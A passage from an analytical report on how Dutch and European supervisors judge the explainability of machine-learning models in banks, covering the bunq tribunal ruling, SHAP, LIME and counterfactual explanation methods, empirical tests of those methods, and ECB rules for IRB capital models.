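The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a bank may rely on a reasoned assumption as long as this enables it to assess the risks, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*. The law required bunq to establish the purpose of the relationship but did not prescribe how. Having accepted the profile, the tribunal also rejected DNB's objection to the monitoring built on it. It also allowed bunq to update the files of existing business customers using information it already had, without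 questioning them again.

The burden of proof was on DNB. Vixio's *‘A Historic Day’* (2022) quotes the tribunal as saying that the law "does not prescribe exactly how banks must screen their customers". bunq had explained in detail how its AI-based method worked and why it minimised the risk of money laundering, and DNB had not proved that the method was unlawful. For business customers, DNB had not made clear why bunq needed to ask more questions. According to DNB's later summary of the ruling, the tribunal also found no proof of a breach of the decree's article on analysing integrity risks. The tribunal struck out demands for an external validation and a statement by management, because bunq could end the proven breaches without them.

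Three breaches stood. bunq had not adequately investigated where some customers' money came from, had not met the obligation to identify its customers' ultimate beneficial owners, and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, whose public positions carry a higher risk of corruption. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) emphasised these three and acknowledged that DNB had not sufficiently substantiated others. bunq (2022) announced that it had won "a historic court case" on the use of modern technology.

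bunq's description makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The case concerned methods of screening customers, especially whether a bank must question them or may rely on data. The tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone could explain an individual output of bunq's AI, or how good such an explanation would have to be. Its ruling is therefore not a test of explainability, and it does not establish that banks may use models they cannot explain. If anything, bunq benefited from being able to explain its method in court.

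The ruling still matters to a supervisor that relies on an undefined standard. If the law leaves the method to the bank, a supervisor cannot establish a breach merely by showing that it would have preferred another method. An examiner who rejects an explanation would probably have to identify the result the law requires and show why the bank could not achieve it with the understanding it had. DNB has drawn a similar lesson. It wrote in 2025 that it can still object that a bank made wrong judgements and so failed to achieve the required result, but that substantiating a breach is even more important under an open norm than under a closed one.

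A supervisor that wants to punish must meet a higher standard of proof. The Dutch judiciary's review *Jaaroverzicht Commissie rechtseenheid 2022* confirms that an authority imposing a fine must prove the breach. DNB accepts that it must do so beyond reasonable doubt. A supervisor would struggle to prove to that standard that an explanation was insufficient if nobody had said beforehand what would be sufficient.

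Banks have less protection when their records are poor. DNB relies on settled case law that in principle lets it assume a bank has provided all the available and relevant information in each file it requests. If a file contains no sign that an analyst assessed an alert, DNB can use that against the bank, and documents the bank draws up later do not undo the breach. The same reasoning could apply to models, so a bank that first explains a model in writing after the examination has begun may struggle to convince DNB that it understood the model at the time.

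### Enforcement after the ruling

DNB had also fined bunq twice in August 2020 for breaches between 2015 and 2018. It revised these fines after the tribunal's ruling. In August 2023 the Rotterdam court reduced them sharply, but agreed that bunq had broken the law in several files and that DNB could reasonably fine it. According to DNB's *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V*, both sides said in a telephone call in September 2023 that they would rather look ahead than appeal.

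By then DNB had completed another investigation. It examined 36 customer files in 2022 and found bunq's continuous monitoring inadequate in 24 of them. In May 2025 it fined bunq €2.6 million for breaches between January 2021 and May 2022, based on detailed accounts of four high-risk customers. bunq called the four files unrepresentative and said that eight of the ten most recent files had met the legal standard. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, although bunq could still go to court.

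The tribunal's ruling clearly influenced how DNB built this case. Because the law leaves the method open, DNB did not comment on how bunq had set up its monitoring and declined to discuss whether the combination of rules and machine learning was effective. It considered only whether each file as a whole showed that bunq had achieved what the law required. DNB could therefore fine bunq over transactions the system had missed without first proving anything about the model.

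DNB took a similar approach in July 2026, when it fined ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, €8.5 million for failing to monitor some high-risk customers adequately between September 2023 and September 2024. DNB described the monitoring as "insufficiently critical, thorough and decisive", according to Xinhua's *Dutch bank ABN AMRO fined over shortcomings in anti-money laundering framework* (2026). Neither this fine nor bunq's 2025 fine depended on a finding that the bank could not explain a model. DNB can prove inadequate monitoring from customer files, but in a case about explanation alone it would have to argue in court about a standard it has not defined.

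## How can anyone test whether an explanation is sufficient?

To win a case about explanation alone, DNB would need evidence that the bank's explanation was insufficient. Researchers have developed ways to check an explanation against the model it describes, and these measurements could provide some of that evidence. But common methods for generating explanations can give different explanations of the same output without any of them being wrong, so it helps to know first what each method calculates.

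### One alert, several correct explanations

Suppose a monitoring model gives each customer a score between 0 and 1, and the bank alerts an analyst when the score reaches 0.50. One customer has made a large cash deposit (A) and dealt with a new foreign counterparty (B). The model's score depends on these two facts as follows.

| Large cash deposit (A) | New foreign counterparty (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|
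| No | No | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Here the inputs are the participants and the score is the proceeds. The calculation starts from a reference customer with neither fact, adds the facts one at a time, and records how much each raises the score. If the deposit comes first, it adds 0.10 (from 0.05 to 0.15). If it comes second, it adds 0.70 (from 0.10 to 0.80). Its contribution is the average, 0.40. The counterparty adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.65 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.35. Together with the starting score of 0.05, these contributions add up to the full score of 0.80.

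For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the customer's values and all the others have reference values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always ½. With 100 inputs, there are far too many sets to try, so SHAP approximates the sum.

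The result depends on the reference customer. Suppose the bank instead compares this customer with an importer, for whom new foreign counterparties are normal. The importer's score is 0.10, and the deposit accounts for the whole difference of 0.70. The new foreign counterparty contributes nothing to the difference because both customers have one.

LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour around one customer. The software creates variants of the customer, runs the complex model on them, and fits the simple model to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. Here there are only four possible variants, the rows of the table. If each removed fact halves a variant's weight, the best linear fit adds 0.50 for the deposit and 0.45 for the counterparty. With equal weights it would add 0.40 and 0.35, the same as the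 Shapley values. The weighted fit is poor, because it gives the real customer 0.73 instead of 0.80 and gives a customer with neither fact an impossible score of −0.22.

A counterfactual explanation is easy to find here. Without the deposit the score falls to 0.10, and without the counterparty it falls to 0.15, so removing either one cancels the alert. With real data, someone searching for the smallest change has to choose a rule for comparing changes, for example whether €4,000 less cash is a smaller change than one fewer counterparty.

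These accounts are all correct, but they explain different things. The first Shapley calculation shows how much each of the two facts contributes on average, compared with a customer who has neither. The second shows why this customer scores higher than an importer. LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes in this customer's data, and the counterfactuals show what would have prevented the alert.

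None of them directly shows the most important fact about this model, that it reacts to the combination. Separately the two facts add 0.10 and 0.05, so the remaining 0.60 of the rise comes from their occurring together. If the customer proves that the cash came from selling a car, an analyst who sees only "deposit 0.40, counterparty 0.35" could easily subtract 0.40 and conclude that the customer still scores 0.40, close to an alert. The score without the deposit is actually 0.10.

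### Four things to measure

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. One way to measure it is to predict other scores from the explanation and compare them with the real ones. The first Shapley account, read as a formula, gives 0.45 for a customer with only the deposit, while the model gives 0.15. This test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, which only divides up one score, but people who read the explanation will make such predictions anyway.

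A second measure is stability. If the deposit grows by €1 and the score barely changes, the explanation should barely change either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the known limits of explanation techniques and cite research that found it more common in methods that alter the inputs. LIME can give different explanations when a bank runs it twice on the same customer, because it samples its variants at random. Stability alone isn't enough, since a program that gives "large deposit" as the reason for every customer is perfectly stable. If the model's score jumps at €10,000, a faithful explanation should also change sharply there.

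Agreement between methods is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. Two methods that measure different things should give different results, as the two Shapley calculations do. Two bad methods may also agree because they share a flaw. Agreement is good evidence mainly when the methods measure the same thing and each has passed a fidelity test.

The last measure is usefulness, which depends on the audience. For an analyst, it could be the difference in the share of the model's mistakes they catch with and without the explanation. For a refused borrower, it could be whether following the explanation leads to a loan.

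### Tests on 3,000 refused borrowers

The most thorough public test in lending comes from FinRegLab, a US research centre, and two professors then at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) measured three of these properties, leaving out stability under small changes. The researchers trained several credit models on US credit records from 2009 to 2017, including a logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble. They took 3,000 applicants for whom the XGBoost model predicted a default risk above 10% and treated them as refused. Technology companies and the research team used their explanation tools to name four factors behind each refusal, roughly the number of reasons US lenders give.

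The researchers tested fidelity in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four factors. If these factors account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the second test, they improved the original applicant's values on the four factors and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four factors chosen at random.

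| Model and source of the four factors | Similar applicants the model accepted | Average change in predicted risk | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
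| Logistic regression, random choice | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did only a little better than chance, and improving the factors it identified slightly increased the predicted risk. On the logistic regression, it did better than SHAP in the second test, perhaps because LIME assumes that a model is roughly linear near each applicant. A bank therefore cannot assume that an explanation tool that passes tests on a simple model will also work on a complex one.

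The SHAP rows cover four tools that ranked factors by how much they raised the predicted risk. Two others ranked factors by the absolute size of their effect, which can put factors in the applicant's favour on a list of reasons for refusal. With the worse of these two, the complex models accepted 24% of the similar applicants. A supervisor therefore learns little from being told that a firm uses SHAP, since this one setting made a good tool mediocre.

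Blattner and Spiess could not know the true reasons for each refusal, so their results only compare the tools with one another and with chance. The small effects in the second test are also not necessarily due to flaws in the tools, because in a model with hundreds of inputs, changing even the right four may have little effect.

Even the good tools often chose different factors for the same applicant. For the complex models, two of the four better SHAP tools shared on average only 1.8 of their four factors, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the disagreement was superficial, because a complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may choose different ones. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, the SHAP tools shared 2.3 factors. Lenders already do something like this when they translate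 a model's inputs into reasons for customers.

A wider study, *The disagreement problem in explainable machine learning* by Krishna and colleagues (2022), also found that leading explanation methods often disagree, and that practitioners tend to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb. Such a rule may be reasonable, but a supervisor could ask the bank to write it down before seeing the results.

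The tools did worst when the companies had to find each applicant a realistic path to acceptance within a year. For the logistic regression, the proposals averaged about eight changes per applicant and would have secured acceptance for 80% of applicants. For XGBoost, they averaged 62 changes and would have secured acceptance for 36%, and for the neural network, they averaged 137 changes and would have secured it for 27%. Many of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. Some applicants were so far from the threshold that no realistic path may have existed.

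The paths also had little to do with the reasons for refusal. For about a third of applicants, the two lists shared no factors, and for most applicants two companies' paths shared none either. A single short list may therefore not be able to give both the reasons that best describe a lender's decision and advice that the customer can act on, so the lender may have to choose between them.

Similarly, an explanation can correctly identify the source of a problem in a lender's model and still be a poor guide to fixing it. In a shorter paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that companies tried removing the inputs that their tools had linked most strongly to differences between groups of applicants. The models did not become significantly fairer, and they predicted default much less well. Automated searches for fairer models worked better.

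### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also check an explanation by inventing the data, so that they know which inputs matter. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, generated 250 artificial loan datasets, each with 50,000 to 150,000 borrowers, 45 to 100 inputs, and a default rate between 3% and 7%. They controlled each input's importance by varying how much its values differed between borrowers who defaulted and those who did not, and by adding errors and gaps. They then trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on each dataset.

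The researchers compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the borrowers and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. They scored each method's ranking of the inputs against the true ranking, from 0 to 1, with more than three quarters of the weight on the top ten. For XGBoost, SHAP averaged 0.66 and permutation importance 0.56. For the neural network, both averaged about 0.56. The results varied widely, with SHAP's score on XGBoost ranging from 0.34 to 0.87. In one dataset, SHAP correctly identified the most important input but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th.

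The inputs in these datasets were almost uncorrelated, which is unrealistic because income, savings and house value tend to rise together. Both methods create implausible borrowers when they change one of these without the others. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, a summary that shares its title with the 2025 journal version of the work, describes one dataset in which the ten most important inputs had an average correlation of 0.4. SHAP again identified the most important input, but it ranked the second most important 3rd and the third most important 8th. One dataset is too few to show how much correlation matters.

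Alonso and Carbó's test compares explanations with the inputs that matter in the data, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model. If a neural network fails to learn that an input matters, a faithful explanation should rank that input low, and the test would count the explanation as wrong. XGBoost also predicted defaults better than the neural network, which may be part of why its explanations scored higher. The test can still help a bank check whether a model and an explanation tool together would lead its staff to the right conclusions, but it is less useful for finding out which of the two is at fault.

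### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) studied online advice on life insurance in France, where the adviser must explain a recommendation in terms of the client's characteristics. They first asked lay users and consumer-protection regulators what they needed from an explanation, then tested several formats with a simplified robo-adviser, a program that recommends financial products. Compared with no explanation, explanations based on the client's characteristics improved neither users' understanding nor their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Explanations given as a dialogue increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment.

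In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw which features had influenced an AI system relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they made worse decisions than people who had no AI. Explanations that showed similar past cases worked better, because participants accepted more good advice without losing accuracy when the advice was bad.

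*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) supports only half of this. Participants who saw examples were again more willing to accept correct advice than those who saw influential features, although the estimated difference ranged from 0.3% to 32.9%. But they were less likely to stick to their own correct judgement when the AI system was wrong. Both studies indicate that the form of an explanation matters, but neither shows that any one form is safe.

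Explanations more reliably persuade people to accept advice. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants ran a lemonade stand in a game with real money at stake. Explanations made them more willing to pay for an algorithm's advice and reduced their loss of trust after it failed. A supervisor should worry if customers keep trusting a system that has just failed them, though a firm that sells advice might consider these results a success.

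User preferences are also a poor guide to whether an explanation is sufficient. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that users did not much like counterfactual explanations except after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. This suggests that counterfactuals suit refused borrowers, but it does not show that borrowers act on them successfully.

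A bank could run a similar experiment on its own analysts. It could mix 50 alerts it knows to be mistaken into a normal workload, show the explanations to only half the analysts, and compare how many mistakes each half catches. If the explanations make no difference, they are probably of little use in that job, even if they describe the model accurately.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

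The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In her view, a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one customer in ten, and the bank may not know which one. The bank also has to check both the model and the explanation, since a strange result could come from either.

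Rudin also denied that black boxes are usually more accurate. For structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a loan application, she argued that careful work often produces a simple model that is just as accurate. In her best-known example, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. She proposed barring black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, she suggested requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models as well.

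The argument about fidelity applies best to LIME, which replaces the complex model with a simple one. It is less convincing against counterfactuals and exact Shapley values. In the alert example, the score does fall to 0.10 without the deposit, and the Shapley contributions do add up to the real score. These explanations are incomplete, but so is any competent doctor's explanation to a patient. They become misleading when someone uses them to answer a question they do not address, as the analyst did with the car sale.

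The evidence on whether complex models are more accurate is mixed. Blattner and colleagues found that the more complex credit models in their study generally did better than the simpler ones on both prediction and fairness. But they built the models with standard tools and didn't refine them at length as a lender would, and Rudin claims that simple models benefit from careful work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say complex models may perform better, but they also cite a Canadian report's point that such models are not always more accurate.

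The case for complex models may be stronger in detecting financial crime. In *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*, Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022) write that models that keep learning have produced significantly fewer false alarms than the decision trees and expert rules many banks still use against money laundering. They suggest that this advantage might outweigh the stability that supervisors want elsewhere. They give no figures for the reduction in false alarms, and all three worked for companies that sell AI advice or hardware. However, the two banks in DNB's 2021 study also reported fewer false alarms.

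Banks have options between a short list of rules and an unrestricted black box. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal to constrain a credit model's internal logic during training in order to improve both its predictions and its readability. They also suggest that supervisors could ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones. This is close to Rudin's milder proposal and seems hard to object to, since there is little reason to accept the extra risk of a model that a bank's staff cannot read if the bank cannot show any benefit from it.

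### When the bank chooses its own explanation

A bank under examination may have less reason to choose a revealing explanation method than developers who are looking for a model's faults. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that post hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. The explanation depends on the method, its settings and the reference data, and there is usually no single correct answer to check it against. The party giving the explanation can therefore choose whichever version suits its interests.

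In the alert example, suppose customers complain that the bank treats foreign connections as suspicious. The bank could easily explain the alert by comparing the customer with the importer, which would attribute all 0.70 to the deposit and nothing to the foreign counterparty. The calculation would be correct, but it would hide that there would have been no alert without the new counterparty. Researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately build a model for which standard methods produce misleading explanations.

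Fidelity tests do not solve this problem, because a selective explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model. Using several methods, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for complex models, does not necessarily help either, because a bank that can decide which results to show then has more to choose from. To prevent this, a bank would have to choose its methods and reference customers in advance and report all the results.

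A supervisor has more power than a customer because it can require records of how the bank chose its explanation method and ask the bank to run the model on cases the supervisor selects. In the example, the supervisor can learn everything about the model from four scores, whatever explanation the bank prefers. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that an examiner who can query the model may do better to test it directly than to study explanations of it. If a model has hundreds of inputs, however, an examiner cannot try every combination. Explanations can help the examiner decide where to look, even if the examiner does not fully trust them.

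The objection is strongest for customers, who cannot run the model and usually see only one explanation. It is weaker inside the bank, where analysts and validators mostly want the same thing as the people who explain the model to them, but a development team that wants its model approved still has some interest in giving a reassuring account.

### What remains a matter of judgement

Once a bank has decided which question its explanation should answer, and for whom, it can measure how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, how much the explanation changes when the inputs change slightly, and whether analysts catch more errors with it. The bank cannot choose the question by measurement, however. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues argue that the tests should follow from the problem and the use of the results, not from the type of model. By that principle, a bank would need different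 tests for its explanations of money-laundering alerts and of refused loans, even if the same kind of model produced both.

Someone also has to decide how good an explanation must be. In the test with similar applicants, 4% is clearly better than 28%, but the data don't show whether 8% would be acceptable. That depends on the harm a wrong explanation would do, which may be wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time or losing a family its chance of a mortgage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness or completeness. A supervisor could still set a threshold for one use, but would have to defend it as a policy choice.

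A faithful explanation may also reveal a bad reason. If a model raises the score of everyone who sends money to a particular country, SHAP may show this accurately and consistently, and analysts may understand it perfectly. Whether the bank should treat customers this way is a question about crime, fairness and law, which a better explanation method will not settle.

Measurement is better at showing that an explanation is insufficient than that it is sufficient. If a bank's stated reasons predict the model's behaviour no better than randomly chosen ones, a supervisor can reject them without defining sufficiency. Some of the LIME tools in the FinRegLab study would have failed even that test on the complex models.

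## Can a rule that names no model type still rule some out?

EU law does not say which types of model a bank may use to calculate its capital, but the people who discussed capital models in DNB's 2021 study said that only logistic regression was in use. Capital models are therefore a good test of DNB's position on money laundering, under which a bank may choose any model it can explain. The burden of proof differs, though, because DNB judges a monitoring system while the bank is using it and has to prove any breach, whereas a bank must convince its supervisor before it can use a capital model.

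### What the capital rules demand

The Capital Requirements Regulation sets the rules for credit risk. A bank approved to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, sorts them into grades of similar risk, and enters the results in a formula that sets its capital. A bank without approval uses the standardised approach, for which the European Union has fixed relatively conservative parameters. Regulators worried about opaque models from the start. In a 2001 paper quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a black box that bank staff do not understand well provides no confidence in the ratings.

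Article 179 of the regulation requires estimates to be "plausible and intuitive" and based on the material drivers of risk. This is harder to check in a complex model than in a small regression. A tree ensemble might rate shops as riskier when their card takings suddenly rise. This could be correct, because some owners sell off their stock before closing, but most loan officers would expect the opposite, and the bank has to find the reason before it can call the estimate intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a similar point from the Dutch supervisors, who wrote in 2024 that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. Article 179 can therefore exclude a real relationship that nobody has explained yet.

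The bank must also document its ratings so that outsiders can understand and reproduce them. For a ten-variable regression, this takes a page. If the bank uses machine learning, the ECB (2026) expects it, in the *Guide to internal models*, to store the seeds of any random numbers used in training and sometimes the exact order of the training data, because a different order can produce a different model. This is possible but laborious. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, received one *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* from a respondent with experience of several banks' models. The response notes that security updates to open-source software make it hard to preserve the environment in which a bank trained its model.

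Article 174 requires human judgement alongside the model, and a weak explanation makes that judgement less reliable. An analyst may lower a company's rating because its turnover has fallen, without knowing that the model has already taken this into account, so the bank counts the fall twice.

Under Article 145, a bank applying for the IRB approach must already have used broadly compliant rating systems for at least three years. This rule may explain why interviewees told DNB's researchers that a new model had to run for three years as a shadow model, producing results that did not yet affect the bank's capital. They also said approval took at least 18 months. If the two periods run one after the other, a bank waits at least four and a half years to benefit from a new model. But Article 145 covers a bank's application for the approach as a whole, so a bank that already has approval may not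 have to wait as long for each later model.

Even after a model is approved, a bank needs prior approval for material changes but only has to notify the supervisor of other changes, according to iason's *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026). This requirement is awkward for models that keep learning, because retraining can alter them so much that the supervisor considers the result a new model.

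### Wording, cost and delay

A rule that names no model type can still exclude a model by its wording, if the model lacks a property the rule requires. It can also exclude a model if approval comes too late to be of much use, or if the bank could prove that the model complies but the evidence would cost more than the model is worth. A bank with enough money and patience can overcome the cost and delay, and a supervisor can reduce both without a change in the law, but neither can do much about the wording.

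An Italian case shows that the wording does not exclude tree ensembles. Di Biasi, Gnutti and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning for Credit risk* that the ECB validated a capital model with machine-learning components in May 2021. They do not name the bank, but two of them worked at Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, whose *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* describes what appears to be the same model. The model covers about 500,000 small businesses, each owing the bank less than €1 million.

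The bank kept its traditional methods for financial statements and credit-register data. It added modules for new sources, such as current-account transactions and card payments, and built some of these modules with machine learning, including XGBoost. To show that the estimates were plausible and intuitive, it used several explanation methods, of which SHAP proved the most effective, and ran a logistic regression on the same data for comparison. It also had to hire specialists, invest in computing and design a separate validation process, which might well have led a smaller bank to give up.

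The bank rejected deep learning because of its complexity and chose methods still comparable to logistic regression, so no supervisor had to judge the most complex models. The case therefore shows that a partly opaque model can pass, but not that a neural network could.

The Dutch interviewees described banks using regressions in the same year that the ECB accepted Intesa's model under the same regulation, so the text of the law cannot fully explain the difference. Supervisors may have applied it differently. WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks’ machine learning use* reported complaints that national regulators' differing approaches had made competition unequal. Banks also differed in how much they were willing to spend on an application that might be rejected. The respondent with experience of several banks said that very few used machine learning for capital, and that most would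 not risk the investment until they had seen official guidance or the first movers' results. The respondent also blamed factors other than rules about explanation, namely the pandemic, a lack of skills, senior managers' limited awareness and short data histories.

Intesa expected a decision on a second model, for retail customers, in 2022. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still cited Intesa as their example of machine learning in capital calculation.

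### How the German authorities came to accept grey boxes

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, said in its 2018 report *Big data meets artificial intelligence* that it would not accept a model that a firm presented as an unexplainable black box.

Two years later, Germany's central bank took a more relaxed view in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020). The Bundesbank proposed that supervisors assess machine learning case by case, without prior approval, because a general approval requirement could impede innovation and would create massive administrative burdens. Capital models would still need approval, since a bank that uses one departs from the standard rules and defines its own method. The Bundesbank wrote that a black box was not a "no go" if the risks remained under control, but that a bank with a less transparent model needed stronger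 controls elsewhere. It argued that not every use needs a perfect explanation, and that human decisions and conventional models can be hard to explain too.

BaFin and the Bundesbank then worked out how this would apply to risk models, including capital models, in the consultation paper *Machine learning in risk models* (2021). The paper lists characteristics that attract more scrutiny, such as a complex method, frequent adaptation, large or unstructured datasets, and an important or highly automated use, rather than strictly defining machine learning. It compares two imaginary capital models: a logistic regression with a few variables, and a combination of conventional models and a neural network that uses many variables, some of them unstructured. The network has most of the characteristics to a greater degree, so it would be inspected more intensively and its developers would have to justify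 the loss of comprehensibility, but the authorities did not rule it out.

Firms welcomed this approach but had hardly used machine learning to calculate capital, according to BaFin and the Bundesbank's 2022 summary of responses, *Machine learning in risk models*. They did use it against money laundering and fraud, and to test their traditional models. One respondent had found no regulation that would prevent machine learning in principle. Another complained that inspectors required "a degree of transparency and measurability that does not appear to be available". Both can be right, because the text of a rule may allow a model even when the firm cannot produce the evidence an inspector wants. Respondents also asked for faster approval, and some said that explanation methods took so much effort that only an extraordinary gain in performance could justify them.

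The phrase "grey box", which sums up the German position, comes from a Bundesbank board member, though BaFin published it on its website. Wuermeling (2022), in *Machine learning in risk models*, used it for a balance between the need for explanation and the freedom to choose a model. In a speech the same month, Wuermeling said that explainable and plausible overall behaviour mattered more than supervisors' ability to verify every detail. On this view, supervisors should ask whether the model behaves as they would expect where they can check its decisions. This is much less strict than checking every step, but a bank still cannot tell from it how opaque a model the supervisor will accept.

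### What the European authorities added

The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) attributes the low use of machine learning in capital models partly to doubts about whether it can comply with the rules. Most banks still used variants of regression. The EBA received only 14 responses to its consultation and warned that the industry had little experience, so the report is better evidence of uncertainty than of what supervisors would reject. The EBA repeated its recommendations for prudent use, which it said respondents had broadly supported.

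Banks that used machine learning mainly used it to rank borrowers and rarely to set the default rate for each grade. One reason, according to one respondent, is that default rates must reflect long-run averages, and new sources of data often do not go back far enough. Even a bank that could fully explain its model might have to wait years for enough data.

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide, after the industry asked for clarification. The ECB wanted machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The section, which remains in the June 2026 version, applies to complex, hard-to-explain models that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or may need a lot of data. Logistic regression is outside the definition.

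The guide does not prohibit any of these models, but it makes them more expensive to use:

- The bank must justify the model's complexity and avoid complexity it does not need.
- Its validators should review the explanation tools, as well as the model, at least once a year.
- Developers, validators, auditors, senior managers and the board all need enough knowledge of machine learning to do their jobs.
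- For highly complex models, or those that keep adapting, the auditors should typically plan a detailed examination every year.
- A first switch from a largely traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning should generally count as a material change, which means that it needs approval.

The ECB is more specific about explanation than DNB has been when dealing with money laundering. If the relationship between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the bank's tools should measure how much each risk driver contributes across all predictions and show how the output varies with that driver. They should also show what the key drivers contributed to each individual prediction. The explanation must at least be "robust, accurate and actionable", where actionable means that staff could act on it, for example by overriding a rating.

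The ECB does not set a minimum accuracy. A list of contributions can also meet the guide's literal requirements and still mislead, as the Shapley values did in the cash deposit example. The guide partly deals with this by requiring a set of tools and a record of their weaknesses.

The ECB gave up some neutrality for clarity by naming machine learning. Intesa had asked for technology-neutral approval without tests specific to machine learning. The German Banking Industry Committee argued that machine-learning algorithms are not inherently more complex than traditional methods, and that the particular application is decisive. The objection has some merit. A very large regression can be harder to follow than a small tree ensemble, yet only the ensemble could fall under the machine-learning section. The regression would still have to meet the regulation's general requirements, so the label only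 affects how much the bank has to prove.

### How much accuracy do simple models lose?

If simple models predict almost as well as complex ones, excluding the complex ones does little harm. Di Biasi and colleagues measured the difference in three steps, using the accuracy ratio, which is 0 for a model that ranks borrowers no better than chance and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly. They started with a model that used neither new data nor new algorithms.

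| Change to the model | Further increase in accuracy ratio |
|---|---|
| Add new data, processed with traditional methods | 5% |
| Process the new data with machine learning | 5% |
| Also use machine learning to combine the modules | 1% |

Half of the gain in the final model therefore came from data that a regression could also use. The bank left out the last step because it was already satisfied with the results. The evidence comes from a single portfolio. The paper presents its cases as successes, and it was written largely by people who worked for the bank or for CRIF, a credit-data company. The paper does not report the starting ratio, so it is hard to tell how much the 5% matters.

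Still, the results suggest that simple models lose more on transaction data, which contain many small signals that interact, than on the financial statements and credit records for which the bank kept its traditional methods. The EBA expected machine learning to help most where existing models ranked borrowers poorly. The respondent with experience of several banks preferred simpler models unless the gain was large enough to justify the complexity, and reported that moderately complex models performed very well. Complex models generally did better in the FinRegLab tests, though the tests did not include a lender's refinements. A good regression often seems to lose little on traditional data, but a supervisor should not assume this for every portfolio.

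### Is the filter proportionate?

The best argument for a strict filter is that mistakes in a capital model can benefit the bank that makes them. Suppose a bank has 10,000 equal mortgages, of which 200 will default within a year. Its model sorts them into a safe grade and a risky grade of 5,000 each. On new loans, 50 of the defaults fall in the safe grade and 150 in the risky one, so the real default rates are 1% and 3%. On the loans the model learned from, it sorts better because it has partly memorised them, and the safe grade has only 20 defaults and the risky one 180, or 0.4% and 3.6%.

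If the bank takes its default rates from those old loans, the average is still correct at 2%, but the capital is not. For mortgages, the regulation's formula for the capital needed per euro lent is

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85 ) − PD ]

PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The part in square brackets averages 0.150 with the real default rates and 0.137 with the memorised ones, so the bank holds about 8% too little capital. Capital rises less than proportionally with PD, so moving the two estimates further apart lowers the total. The ECB warns of this kind of bias in its guide and says the underlying problem is more pronounced with machine learning.

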